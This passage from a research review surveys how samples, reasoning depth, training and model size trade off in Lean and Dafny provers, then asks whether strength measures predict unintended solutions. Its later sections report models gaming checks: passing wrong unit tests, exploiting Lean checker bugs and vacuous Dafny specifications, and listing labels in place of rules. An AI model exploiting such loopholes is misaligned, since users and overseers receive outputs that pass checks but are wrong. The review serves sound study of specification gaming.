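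In some recent systems, the boundary between solver and model is hard to draw. In *ReaComp* (2026), coding agents write symbolic solvers at a one-time cost, and the solvers then run without calling a language model. On a difficult set of tasks that required programs of 2 to 20 steps, an agent working directly on each problem solved 24.9% at a cost of $224. Repeated sampling from a language model solved 68.4%, and the generated solvers together solved 84.7%. A baseline for the solvers' outputs could start before the agents write them, which would credit the solvers with the knowledge the agents put into the code, or afterward, which would treat that knowledge as given.

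## How samples, depth, training and model size trade against each other

We can measure longer attempts, repeated attempts, model size and training compute on a single scale only if they trade against each other at stable rates. A dollar spent on longer attempts, for example, would always have to achieve as much as, say, two dollars spent on repeated attempts. Recent work on Lean proofs lets us check whether such rates exist.

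### Reading an exchange rate from two curves

A cost–success curve shows what share of problems an optimizer solves at each average cost. To get an exchange rate between two optimizers, we pick a success rate, read each optimizer's average cost from its curve, and divide one cost by the other.

Moalla and colleagues ran h1 on PutnamBench using the model DeepSeek V4 Flash, with and without the reflection step that summarizes progress after each rejected proof.

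| Problems solved | Cost per problem with reflection | Cost per problem without reflection | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 69.5% | $0.40 | $0.57 | 1.4 |
| 75.6% | $0.46 | $0.78 | 1.7 |
| 82.4% | $0.69 | $1.96 | 2.8 |
| 89.0% | $1.08 | not reached | none |

No fixed ratio converts the cost with reflection into the cost without it. Applying the ratio at 69.5% to the $0.69 in the third row gives a predicted cost of $0.98 without reflection, which is half the true figure. The last row has no ratio.

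A local rate is still useful. Someone who wants to solve about three quarters of PutnamBench with this model and software can expect to spend about 1.7 times as much without reflection as with it. The rate is reliable only near the point where we measured it, and only if everything else stays the same.

Two models' cost curves can also cross. h1 cost $6.32 per problem to solve 95.5% of PutnamBench with Gemini 3.1 Pro and $6.63 with GPT-5.5. Solving 99.7% cost $11.44 per problem with Gemini and $9.17 with GPT-5.5. Gemini was 5% cheaper at the lower target and 25% more expensive at the higher one.

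The software around the models can also change which of two models does better. In the AxProverBase loop, Gemini 3 Flash did worse than Claude Opus 4.5 on a set of 100 PutnamBench problems. In h1, with a cap of $20 per problem, Gemini 3 Flash solved 69 and Opus 4.5 solved 61. Invalid library imports may partly explain the reversal. In AxProverBase, 42% of Gemini 3 Flash's failed compilations stopped at one, compared with 0.6% of Opus 4.5's. h1 imports the whole library in advance, so neither model can fail in this way.

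### Longer attempts and more attempts

With a fixed budget, we can run one attempt longer or start several. Moalla and colleagues compared these options on five open problems posed by Paul Erdős. They ran h1 with Gemini 3.1 Pro 16 times on each problem, then calculated what would have happened if they had run attempts in groups and stopped each group at its first accepted proof.

Single attempts reached a success rate of at most 82.5%, at a mean cost of $138, including failures. Groups of three needed $202, about 1.5 times as much, to reach at least that rate. But when the attempts ran to their end, groups of three succeeded about 96% of the time and groups of six more than 99%.

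The balance also varied by problem. On Erdős 152, groups of ten did better than the smaller groups tested, reaching 87.5% at $483, until groups of six reached 94.2% at $535.

A hypothetical example from the same paper helps explain why repeated attempts can work better than one. Each attempt succeeds after $1 with probability 0.8, succeeds after $100 with probability 0.1, and otherwise fails after $100. A single attempt succeeds 90% of the time and costs $20.80 on average. Two parallel attempts succeed 99% of the time and cost $9.92 on average, because one usually succeeds quickly and the other can then be stopped. Restarts help solvers with heavy-tailed running times for the same reason.

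Continuing an attempt has an advantage over starting a new one when later work builds on earlier work. For example, h1 keeps the lemmas it has already proved, whereas a new attempt has to find them again.

Studies of trained provers also disagree about whether it is better to make more attempts or to spend more computation on each one. *OProver* (2026) splits a fixed budget between independent attempts and rounds of repair, in which the prover corrects its own proof using Lean's feedback. For models with 8 and 32 billion parameters, 16 rounds of repair gave the best results at every medium or large budget. *EconProver* (2025) reports that more attempts worked better for DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B on MiniF2F. Eight short attempts, at 443 tokens each, solved 63.1% of the problems, while one attempt with long reasoning solved 58.6% and used 4,488 tokens, about 27% more than the eight together.

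The kind of depth probably explains much of the difference. The long attempt in *EconProver* adds reasoning before the proof is complete, while each extra round in *OProver* starts from errors that Lean has found. Any estimate of how many repeated attempts an extra step can replace therefore has to specify what feedback that step gets from the verifier.

Li and colleagues let the search decide at each step whether to start a new proof or repair a failed one. The simplest version picks at random from the original problem and all the failed proofs so far. If it picks the problem, the prover starts afresh; otherwise, the prover repairs the failed proof it picked. Under this rule, only about 5 of the first 64 proofs would be fresh starts on average. A better version uses a second model, trained to estimate which choice is most promising, so the balance between fresh starts and repairs can differ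 between problems.

### Reasoning effort and context length

The amount of reasoning before each action is another form of depth. Moalla and colleagues ran h1 on the 100 PutnamBench problems with Gemini 3.1 Pro at different effort settings. At low effort it solved 89 problems, at an average cost of $20.63 per problem attempted. At high effort it solved 99, at an average of $5.34. More reasoning makes each turn more expensive, but at high effort the model needed far fewer compilations.

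The low-effort runs cost almost four times as much as the high-effort runs and were less successful, so we can't calculate a useful exchange rate between the two settings. Ranking the settings by spending would also put the less successful one first.

Context length follows a different pattern. h1's context grows with every turn until a reflection replaces it with a short summary. Moalla and colleagues tested different limits on the number of turns between reflections, using the PutnamBench subset and FATE-X, a set of 100 algebra problems at or above PhD qualifying exam level.

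| Turns between reflections | PutnamBench subset, Gemini 3 Flash | FATE-X, Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 39 |
| 10 | 72 | 65 |
| 200 | 60 | 52 |

Reflecting after every turn roughly doubled the cost of each solved problem compared with reflecting every 10 turns, because the provider could reuse almost none of the earlier input. Reflecting every 50 turns gave similar results to every 10. At 200 turns, the longer contexts made each token cheaper, since 86% of the input came from the cache, but the model solved fewer problems.

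The best interval may depend on the model. GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six problems from the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad both with an interval of 50 turns, at $8.33 per problem, and with an interval of 200 turns, at $8.07 per problem. Six problems are too few to show whether stronger models generally handle long contexts better.

### Model size and number of samples

The 4-billion-parameter model in *Pythagoras-Prover* narrowly beat the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-Prover-V2 on MiniF2F with a quarter of the attempts. When both models had 32 attempts, it led by 86.1% to 82.4%. The models also differ in training data and method, so these results don't show that extra parameters do harm.

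Comparing models within a family removes much of this difference. *Pythagoras-Prover* collects scores that include three pairs in which a small model with many attempts roughly matches a large model with 32 attempts.

| Family | Small model | Large model with 32 attempts | Ratio of parameters | Ratio of attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goedel-Prover-V2 | 8B, 1,024 attempts: 87.9% | 32B: 88.1% | 4 | 32 |
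| Pythagoras-Prover | 4B, 2,048 attempts: 89.8% | 32B: 89.8% | 8 | 64 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | 7B, 8,192 attempts: 82.0% | 671B: 82.4% | 96 | 256 |

In every family, the factor by which the small model needed more attempts was larger than the factor by which it had fewer parameters. If all attempts are equally long and computation is proportional to parameters, the small Goedel and Pythagoras models used 8 times as much computation as the large ones. For DeepSeek the factor is 2.7 by total parameters, but about 48 if we count only the roughly 37 billion parameters that the 671-billion-parameter model uses for each token. Within these families, the larger model therefore reached these scores with less computation, the opposite of what the comparison between families suggests.

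Part of the 4-billion-parameter model's success comes from its training data. It learned from about 800,000 verified examples with proofs that Goedel-Prover-V2-32B wrote, so it gained some of the larger prover's ability, which its parameter count does not reflect.

The training method also matters. Another 4-billion-parameter model was trained on the same final data using diffusion, which fills in masked parts of a proof instead of always writing the next token. It solved 63.25% of MiniF2F with 32 attempts, about 23 percentage points below the next-token model of the same size. Part of the gap comes from a shorter context limit, which was needed to keep diffusion training stable.

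Rögnvaldsson and colleagues also compared the two Goedel models on 85 PutnamBench problems, measuring computation as parameters multiplied by output tokens. The 32-billion-parameter model solved 40% of the problems with less computation than the 8-billion-parameter model needed to solve 20%. The test favours the larger model, because they selected problems that the larger model had already solved in an earlier evaluation with self-correction. Software that first split each problem into lemmas closed much of the gap. The smaller model solved 48 problems with it, compared with 23 when it wrote whole proofs with up to 256 attempts each.

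Self-correction also complicates comparisons by number of attempts, because each self-correcting attempt can include three rounds of generation. With 32 attempts on PutnamBench, Goedel-Prover-V2 with self-correction solved 57 problems. The 32-billion-parameter Pythagoras model, using only fresh attempts, solved 48 with 32 attempts and 59 with 64.

At larger budgets, 184 self-correcting attempts solved 86 problems and 1,024 fresh attempts solved 88. The fresh attempts averaged about 18,700 tokens each, or 19.2 million per problem. If every self-correcting attempt used all three rounds, each generated about 63,800 tokens, or 11.7 million per problem, which is 39% fewer than the fresh attempts.

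*Pythagoras-Prover* instead counts attention work. A language model compares each new token with all the tokens before it, so generating a tokens from an input of m tokens takes

m·a + a(a + 1)/2

comparisons. Later rounds of self-correction start from long inputs, which makes their tokens more expensive. By this count, self-correction needed 1.95 × 10^11 comparisons per problem and fresh attempts needed 1.85 × 10^11, so fresh attempts were about 5% cheaper. Neither count covers all the computation, and the two provers also had different training, so this is not a clean test of repair against repetition.

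### Training and inference

In the best-known measurement of the trade-off between training and inference, Jones (2021) found that ten times as much training compute in Hex reduced the search needed for the same playing strength by a factor of about fifteen. The relationship was close to a straight line when both amounts were plotted on logarithmic scales.

Training can replace search only up to a point, because a search cannot examine fewer than one position. Jones tested searches of up to 512 positions. At the measured rate, going from the largest search to the smallest would take about 200 times as much training compute. Jones had expected search to need much less compute than training, and suggested that it could substitute for training so easily because a search has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to improve play in all of them.

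With a stable rate like this, we could plan a whole budget. Let C be the training compute, t the inference compute for each use, and M the number of uses. Suppose that, for a fixed level of performance, t = K·C^(−a), where K is a constant. The total is

C + M·K·C^(−a)

It is lowest where the derivative is zero:

1 − a·M·K·C^(−a−1) = 0, so C = a·M·t

For Hex, a = log₁₀ 15 ≈ 1.18, so the best plan uses 1.18 times as much compute for training as for all later use. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) cites a hypothesis by Villalobos and Atkinson that doubling training compute and halving inference compute leaves a language model's performance unchanged. If so, a = 1, and the best plan divides compute equally between training and later use.

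Measurements on language models suggest a less stable rate. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, fitted scaling laws to 106 models with between 5 million and 901 million parameters. They used eight simple language and reasoning tasks, rather than proofs or programs. One of their laws predicts a loss, which is lower when the model is more likely to succeed at least once in k samples:

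loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β + G/k^γ

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants estimated from the data.

This law gives an exchange rate between parameters and samples. A 1% increase in N lowers the loss in proportion to αA/N^α, and a 1% increase in k lowers it in proportion to γG/k^γ. The first quantity divided by the second is the percentage increase in samples that has the same effect as a 1% increase in parameters. This rate changes with both N and k. In an invented example with γ = 0.3, if 1% more parameters is equivalent to 0.5% more samples at k = 10, it is equivalent to about 2% more at k = 1,000. For a given model, the loss cannot fall below E + A/N^α + B/D^β, however large k becomes.

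Roberts and colleagues then looked for the best combination under fixed training and inference budgets, where one pass through a 70-billion-parameter model takes as much compute as 70 samples from a 1-billion-parameter model. They found that the best models were much smaller than usual and trained on far more than the customary 20 tokens per parameter. This doesn't contradict the results for families of provers, because they gave smaller models more training tokens to use up the same training budget, while the comparisons within families do not hold training compute fixed.

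Two theoretical papers give reasons why the rate should change. *Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail* (2026) analyses a simple linear model in which more training also makes additional samples more effective. Training therefore helps more than a fixed rate suggests, until this effect levels off. In the mathematical model of *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), extra inference is better than extra training when the task is easy and the reward model is good, but its advantage shrinks as the task gets harder.

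The closest evidence for Lean provers comes from DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 and Leanabell-Prover-V2, where further training had the same effect as allowing two to eight times as many attempts.

Comparisons between general-purpose models show a similar range. On 100 formalized research conjectures with known solutions, h1 solved 66 with Gemini 3.1 Pro at a cap of $25 per problem. GPT-5.6 Sol matched this at a cap below $9, almost three times lower. We can't convert the difference into training compute because neither developer discloses how much it used.

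On one theorem in group theory, more inference did not help. Moalla and colleagues ran h1 on it eleven times with Claude Opus 4.7, for a total of 255 hours and $6,000, and every attempt failed. h1 proved the theorem with a better model, GPT-5.6 Sol. MerLean, a system that divides a theorem into lemmas, also proved it, using Opus 4.7, in just over three hours.

### Deciding which problems to attempt

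The value of another sample also depends on where we spend it. If a problem's pass rate is p and we have already planned k attempts, one more attempt raises the chance of solving it by

p(1 − p)^k

Suppose we have planned 15 attempts on each of several problems. A sixteenth attempt raises the chance of solving a problem by 2.4 percentage points if its pass rate is 1/16, by about 0.1 points if it is 0.001, and by almost nothing if it is one half. The best plan therefore gives the most attempts to problems of intermediate difficulty and few to those nearly hopeless. Bae (2026), in *Give Up to Get More*, found at least 13 papers that instead gave the hardest problems the most attempts, which works well only when the budget is large enough to solve most problems.

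When a verifier is available, we can stop working on a problem once it is solved, so the only choice is which unsolved problem to try next. Bae compared several rules for this choice by replaying stored samples from older open models. The baseline took the unsolved problems in turn. One alternative was Thompson sampling, which draws a plausible pass rate for each problem from current estimates and tries the problem with the highest draw.

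The information a rule started with had the largest effect on its results. On a set of mathematics problems that a small model found very hard, taking turns solved 14% with an average budget of 16 attempts per problem. Thompson sampling solved 27% when its initial estimates came from a related model's past results on the same problems. Without such information, none of the rules beat taking turns by more than 0.3 percentage points in any test. When the rules had this information, the choice between Thompson sampling and two other standard rules made much less difference on the hardest problems than the information itself.

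The gains were smaller for programs and proofs. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, good initial estimates raised the share of programming problems solved from 5.5% to 9.5% and the share of MiniF2F theorems proved from 40.0% to 42.1%. Giving harder theorems more attempts, as some papers recommend, lowered the MiniF2F result by 4.4 points.

Pass rates are hard to estimate well for new problems. On the mathematics problems, Thompson sampling stopped helping when the rank correlation between the estimated and true pass rates fell to between 0.3 and 0.4. Bae also asked stronger language models to judge each problem's difficulty from its text. For the weakest models, these judgements had correlations of only 0.36 to 0.40 and raised the share solved by at most 1.7 points.

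Rögnvaldsson and colleagues found a similar dependence on information in Lean. Their system saved 28.9% by abandoning unpromising proof plans when it used estimated success rates for each theorem and lemma, and 62.0% when they gave it the true rates. Adding a small amount of random noise to those rates, at a level they call 5%, reduced the saving to 28.2%, and 10% noise reduced it to 17.0%.

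## Whether any measure predicts unintended solutions

The worry that stronger optimizers exploit gaps in specifications can mean two things. A stronger optimizer might return unintended solutions on more of its runs, or unintended solutions might make up a larger share of its accepted outputs. The first can happen without the second. For independent samples and a pass/fail verifier, we can calculate both rates.

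### Calculations for independent samples

The numbers below follow from invented probabilities and are not experimental findings.

In the sorting example, one accepted draw in five is unintended, and best-of-n picks at random among the accepted draws, so the unintended share stays at 20% for every n. With a pass rate of 0.001, the chance that a run returns an unintended program is

0.2 × (1 − 0.999^n)

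which rises from 1.9% at n = 100 to 12.6% at n = 1,000 and levels off at 20%.

The share of unintended solutions across a set of problems can change with n, because a larger n adds successes on harder problems. Suppose we run best-of-n on an easy problem and a hard one. The baseline solves the easy problem as intended with probability 0.1 and in an unintended way with probability 0.0001. For the hard problem, these probabilities are 0.000001 and 0.0001.

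| n | Chance of acceptance, easy problem | Chance of acceptance, hard problem | Unintended share of all accepted outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 65% | 0.1% | 0.25% |
| 100 | nearly 100% | 1.0% | 1.1% |
| 1,000 | nearly 100% | 9.6% | 8.8% |
| 10,000 | nearly 100% | 64% | 39% |
| 100,000 | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | 50% |

The unintended share is 0.1% on the easy problem and 99% on the hard one at every n. The last column varies with n only because the mix of solved problems changes, so a plot of it would misleadingly suggest that stronger optimization causes exploitation.

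The unintended share can also fall as n grows. If the easy problem has the weak specification, with probabilities of 0.1 for an intended solution and 0.02 for an unintended one, and the hard problem has a complete specification and a pass rate of 0.0001, the share falls from about 17% to 8%. We therefore can't predict even the direction of the trend from the number of samples unless we know the baseline's intended and unintended rates on each problem.

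KL divergence has the same weakness. On the sorting task it levels off at 6.9 nats, as it would on any other problem with a pass rate of 0.001, including one whose complete specification rules out unintended solutions.

### A limit on what selection can add

Best-of-n makes no output more than n times as likely as the baseline does, which also limits unintended solutions. We can derive a slightly tighter limit. Let u be the probability that one baseline draw is unintended. Best-of-n can return an unintended output only if at least one of its n draws is unintended, so

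P(best-of-n returns an unintended output) ≤ 1 − (1 − u)^n ≤ n·u

The last step holds because the chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their chances.

On the sorting task, where u = 0.0002, n·u is 20% at n = 1,000, while the true figure is 12.6%. At n = 5,000 and above, n·u is at least 100% and therefore uninformative.

The limit holds for any rule for choosing among the draws, and some rules come close to it. Suppose we keep the shortest accepted program, and the empty-list function is shorter than any correct sort. Best-of-n then returns an unintended program whenever it draws one, so the unintended share of accepted outputs rises with n instead of staying at 20%. It is 21% at n = 100, 29% at n = 1,000 and 86% at n = 10,000.

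An enumerative solver that tries programs in order of size has this preference for short programs built in. It returns the same program every time, so its unintended share on a given problem is either 0% or 100%. Given the incomplete sorting specification, it would return the empty-list function if its grammar allowed that function. But if we remove the last condition from the specification for the maximum of two integers, the solver still returns the correct program, because "the larger number plus one" needs a longer expression. Giving the solver more time changes neither result.

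### Why training can behave differently

Training can change the unintended share on a single problem. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* derives the conditions for this in an idealized form of reinforcement learning that raises the acceptance probability in infinitely small steps. Unintended solutions earn reward, so training makes them more likely, and this effect strengthens as their share grows. Learning to write correct programs instead of rejected ones may also make unintended programs more or less likely relative to correct ones, so it can counteract the first effect or add to it.

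Training can raise the unintended share in one model and lower it in another, even if both start with the same pass rate and the same unintended share. Suppose a model has a separate adjustable score for each program, and a program's probability increases with its score. In this kind of training, an accepted program's score grows in proportion to the program's current probability. If the first model gives 800 correct sorting programs a probability of 0.000001 each and the empty-list function 0.0002, the empty-list function's score at first grows 200 times as fast as that of any correct program, and the unintended share rises. If the second model gives the whole 0.0008 to a single correct program, that program's score grows four times as fast as the empty-list function's, and the unintended share falls.

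*Verifier Errors in RLVR* also proves that a full record of a training run's prompts, outputs, verdicts and probabilities would have the same distribution whether every accepted output was correct or some were unintended, because the verifier gives the same verdicts in both cases. Measures of strength such as the pass rate and KL divergence can be calculated from this record, so they cannot reveal unintended solutions without a separate check of correctness. However, the proof allows any definition of correctness compatible with the verdicts. A measure could still predict the share of unintended solutions fairly well on the kinds of flawed specification people actually write, and only experiments can show whether one does.

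### Two earlier experiments

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, trained agents on flawed rewards in four simulated environments, including traffic control and a video game. They varied the size of the agent's neural network and the length of training, among other things. More capable agents often earned a higher flawed reward but a lower true reward, and in some cases the change was abrupt. In a traffic simulation that rewarded high average speed, larger networks learned to block cars from merging so that highway traffic could keep moving.

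In *Inference Scaling fLaws*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) studied resampling instead of training. In their setup, a model writes programs until one passes a benchmark's unit tests. They used larger sets of tests to find accepted programs that were wrong. Models that were less accurate on a single sample had a higher rate of these false positives. Resampling could not remove them, so a weak model with unlimited attempts could still be less accurate than a strong model with one attempt.

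Greater capability went with more exploitation in Pan and colleagues' study and less in Stroebl and colleagues' study. This is probably partly because the agents in the first study were trained on the flawed reward, while the flawed tests in the second were only used to filter outputs.

### Reinforcement learning and reasoning effort

*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) provides more recent evidence on training, using eight tasks in which a model can score well by doing something its users don't want. In two of them, the model writes code for a programming problem, but one of the unit tests expects a wrong answer. The model exploits the specification if its code passes every test, including the wrong one. In another, a file that should describe a task is empty, and the model can invent an answer that passes a loose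 format check.

They tested four openly available models before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning. The exploit rate rose in all four, with relative increases of 32% to 170%. The average relative increase was 301% on the coding tasks and 43% on the others. They suggest the rate rose more on coding tasks because much of the training involved code.

This is good evidence that reasoning training raises exploit rates on tasks like these, but part of the increase reflects greater competence, because some models could not get far enough in the harder tasks to exploit them before training. Each pair gives only two points, too few to show how the exploit rate depends on the amount of training. In the pair with the smallest increase, the starting model had already learned from the answers of other reasoning models.

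Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also varied reasoning effort in six models. For Gemini 2.5 Pro and two Claude models, the low setting allowed 2,480 reasoning tokens and the high setting 16,000. All six models had higher exploit rates at high effort than at low, but the error bars overlapped for three. More effort also reduced exploitation on at least one task for each model. With reasoning turned off, the two Claude models exploited the tasks at least as often as at any other setting. The number of reasoning tokens is therefore at best a weak predictor of exploitation.

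The size of the training effect differs between sets of tasks. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites a benchmark on which DeepSeek-V3 had an exploit rate of 0.6% and R1-Zero, a version with added reinforcement learning, had 13.9%, about 23 times as high. In the tests by Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues, R1, another model trained from DeepSeek-V3, had a rate only 1.56 times as high as DeepSeek-V3's.

Experiments that vary the verifier help explain such differences. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026), models had to infer a logical rule from labelled examples. The verifier checked only whether the answer gave the right labels, so a model could pass by listing each example's label instead of finding the rule. A stricter check applied the same answer to a logically equivalent version of the task, where a real rule still works but a list of labels fails. Models trained with verifier rewards, such as GPT-5,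 took the shortcut, and did so more often with harder tasks and more inference compute. Older models without this training, such as GPT-4o, did not. In controlled training runs, rewarding answers that passed the weaker check produced the shortcut, while rewarding answers that passed the stricter one eliminated it.

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) kept training fixed at 150 steps and varied the verifier. The task was to explain decisions by citing the features that determined them, and an exact check gave the true score. Training on the exact check raised this score from 0.73 to an average of 0.87. When the check tested only whether the cited features were sufficient, the model added unnecessary ones, in one case citing eight features when three determined the decision. Three of the four kinds of flaw tested caused problems, and the fourth did not. The number of training steps could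 not have predicted these differences, because it was the same each time.

### Weak specifications in Dafny and Lean

*Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (Tan, 2026) gives the clearest example of a model learning to exploit formal specifications. Tan trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write Dafny programs. Programs earned the highest reward if Dafny verified them and partial credit if they only compiled. The average reward on validation problems rose from 0.022 to 0.581 after 430 steps, then fell to 0.539 by step 500, while the reward on training problems kept rising.

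Tan then inspected outputs for five validation problems. One specification required only that the result be at least zero, and the model returned zero, which is an unintended solution. Another specification, about the area of a farm, defined a function that computed the required answer, and the model called that function. This program does what a user would want because it returns the right answer, but it defeats the purpose of the exercise.

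Tan next used a language model to score specifications and removed unfaithful and trivial ones, which left 1,149 of 2,334 Dafny tasks. In a new training run, the reward peaked at 0.247 and ended at 0.097. The difference between 0.581 and 0.247 may not be due to exploitation, because the second run also used tasks from more sources and a different output format, and the filter removed the easiest tasks. Five inspected problems are also too few to estimate an exploit rate.

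Two other studies do give rates, each for a single model. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) used Claude Opus 4.7 in two systems that write Dafny and translate it into another language. In the first, Dafny accepted 99.1% of programs for HumanEval, a set of simple Python problems, but 94.7% of the accepted programs had no postcondition, so Dafny had no required result to check. The second system required a postcondition that referred to a separate specification, but 11.5% of its verified programs still failed hidden tests on one set of Rust problems, and 14.8% on another. Because the model also wrote those specifications, these failure rates reflect how well it writes specifications as well as how it searches for programs.

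*SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8 on fixing 500 real software issues. The model's changes passed the hidden tests on 85.0% of the issues. An automated auditor then searched for inputs on which each change behaved differently from a known correct one. Only 58.2% of the issues had a change that passed both checks, so almost a third of the changes that passed the tests were wrong by this standard.

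When Ma and colleagues gave the model a correct formal specification, 95.1% of its changes passed the tests, and 94.2% both passed the tests and verified against the specification. But when the model had to write the specification itself, only 56% of its specifications passed an audit. The rest usually failed because they covered only part of the required behaviour. With the same model, the quality of the specification greatly affected how far acceptance could be trusted.

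For Lean, *Sage* (2026) gives the example of turning "Is there an integer with property P?" into "Either there is an integer with property P or there isn't." A solver can prove the second statement in one step with a basic law of logic, without answering the question.

Misstated theorems can also be false. Moalla and colleagues ran h1 on 236 formal statements listed as open problems. It settled eight and found short disproofs of several others that misstated the intended conjecture. One version of the Poincaré conjecture, for example, lacked a condition that excludes certain badly behaved spaces. The disproofs were valid and allowed the maintainers to correct the statements, but they did not settle the conjectures. Moalla and colleagues don't report how the frequency of such disproofs changed with the budget or the model.

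In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) ran automatic checks on 13 versions of five Lean benchmarks, about 10,000 problems in total. They found 398 problems for which Lean could confirm a fault, such as a counterexample or contradictory assumptions. Some problems appear in several versions, so these figures don't give a rate for distinct problems. Correcting the faulty statements raised some provers' scores and lowered others', because a fault can make a theorem either trivial or impossible to prove.

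### Faulty checkers

A faulty checker accepts outputs that do not satisfy the specification as written. Experiments should count these failures separately from those caused by a weak specification, because fixing one problem does not fix the other.

While developing the prover NanoProof, Kripner and Straka found a fault in the interactive interface it used to run tactics in Lean. An early version did not pass each step to Lean's kernel, the small core program that checks proofs. NanoProof found 12 incorrect proofs of problems in the MiniF2F validation set that the interface accepted and Lean itself rejected. The interface's developers fixed the fault in April 2025, and Kripner and Straka check every final proof in Lean directly. A search that tries many tactics and keeps whatever passes can find such errors without being trained to exploit them.

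Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe a similar bug in Lean versions before 4.20.0, in which a tactic called "apply?" could report success without a valid proof. At least three published proofs from DeepSeek-Prover-V2 relied on the bug. The researchers conclude that provers trained by reinforcement learning will find and exploit any loophole that increases reward. Three proofs show that this can happen, but they don't show how often it happens or whether more training makes it more likely.

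A checker can also be less strict by design. The tactic `native_decide` relies on compiled code instead of the kernel. When Moalla and colleagues excluded it, AxProverBase lost 35 accepted proofs across nine runs. The theorems may well be true, but the proofs did not meet the stricter standard.

### What the studies varied

None of the studies in the table measured the strength of an optimizer in nats or KL divergence. Gao and colleagues did in their overoptimization experiments, but they used a learned reward model instead of a verifier.

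| Study | Strength axis varied | Main difficulty in interpreting the result |
|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues | network size, training time | simulated environments, not formal specifications |
| Stroebl and colleagues | number of samples, choice of model | models also differed in training data and method |
| Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues, training | before and after reinforcement learning | competence rose as well |
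| Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues, effort | reasoning tokens or effort setting | settings differ between developers |
| Tan | training steps | only five problems inspected |
| Kripner and Straka | none for the incorrect proofs | a count from one faulty interface |
| Moalla and colleagues | none for the misstated conjectures | no exploit rate |
| Vempaty and colleagues | none | the model wrote its own specifications |
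| Ma and colleagues | none | the quality of the specification varied instead |

### An experiment that would test the measures

A direct test would be to run several kinds of optimizer on the same flawed specifications. Researchers could take a few hundred Dafny tasks with complete specifications and delete one condition from each, such as the permutation condition in sorting. An output would count as unintended if it satisfied the weakened specification but violated the complete one. Hidden tests could help classify programs on which Dafny times out.

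The specifications would have to stay fixed. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) points out that if a model writes the specification as well as the program, verification shows only that the program meets that specification.

In Lean, researchers could add contradictory assumptions to theorems and use a method from *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) to detect proofs that exploit them. The method replaces the theorem's conclusion with an arbitrary one and checks whether the proof still compiles. If it does, the proof never depended on the conclusion, most likely because the assumptions contradict one another.

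The optimizers should share a starting point as far as possible. Researchers could take one open model, vary the number of samples from 1 to 10,000, save checkpoints during reinforcement learning, and set several limits on reasoning tokens. They could also test larger models from the same family, and run an enumerative solver and a stochastic search on the smaller tasks. For each run, they would record compute, KL divergence from the starting model where it exists, and success on a separate set of tasks with complete specifications.

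Researchers could then compare optimizers at equal compute, at equal KL divergence and at equal success on the separate tasks. If KL divergence is the right measure, a trained model and best-of-n at the same divergence should have similar unintended shares on the same task. If best-of-n draws independent samples and chooses randomly among accepted outputs, it should keep each task's unintended share at its baseline value. If a trained model's share differs from that baseline, training has changed more than the number of successes.

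The experiment would need about 1,100 independent accepted outputs from each optimizer to distinguish an unintended share of 20% from one of 25% at the usual statistical thresholds. Getting that many from the baseline would take about 1.1 million draws at a pass rate of 0.1%, but only 22,000 at a pass rate of 5%. Outputs for the same task tend to resemble one another, so the actual number needed would be higher.

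Researchers need a separate comparison for faulty checkers. The old Lean interface is convenient for this because they could rerun NanoProof with different search budgets and at different stages of training, then count the proofs that the interface accepts but the kernel rejects.

Researchers should use some of the tasks to fit any relationship between a measure and the share of solutions that are unintended, then use it to predict that share on other tasks, including tasks with a different kind of flaw. A measure that predicts unintended solutions when postconditions are missing may not do so when assumptions contradict each other.
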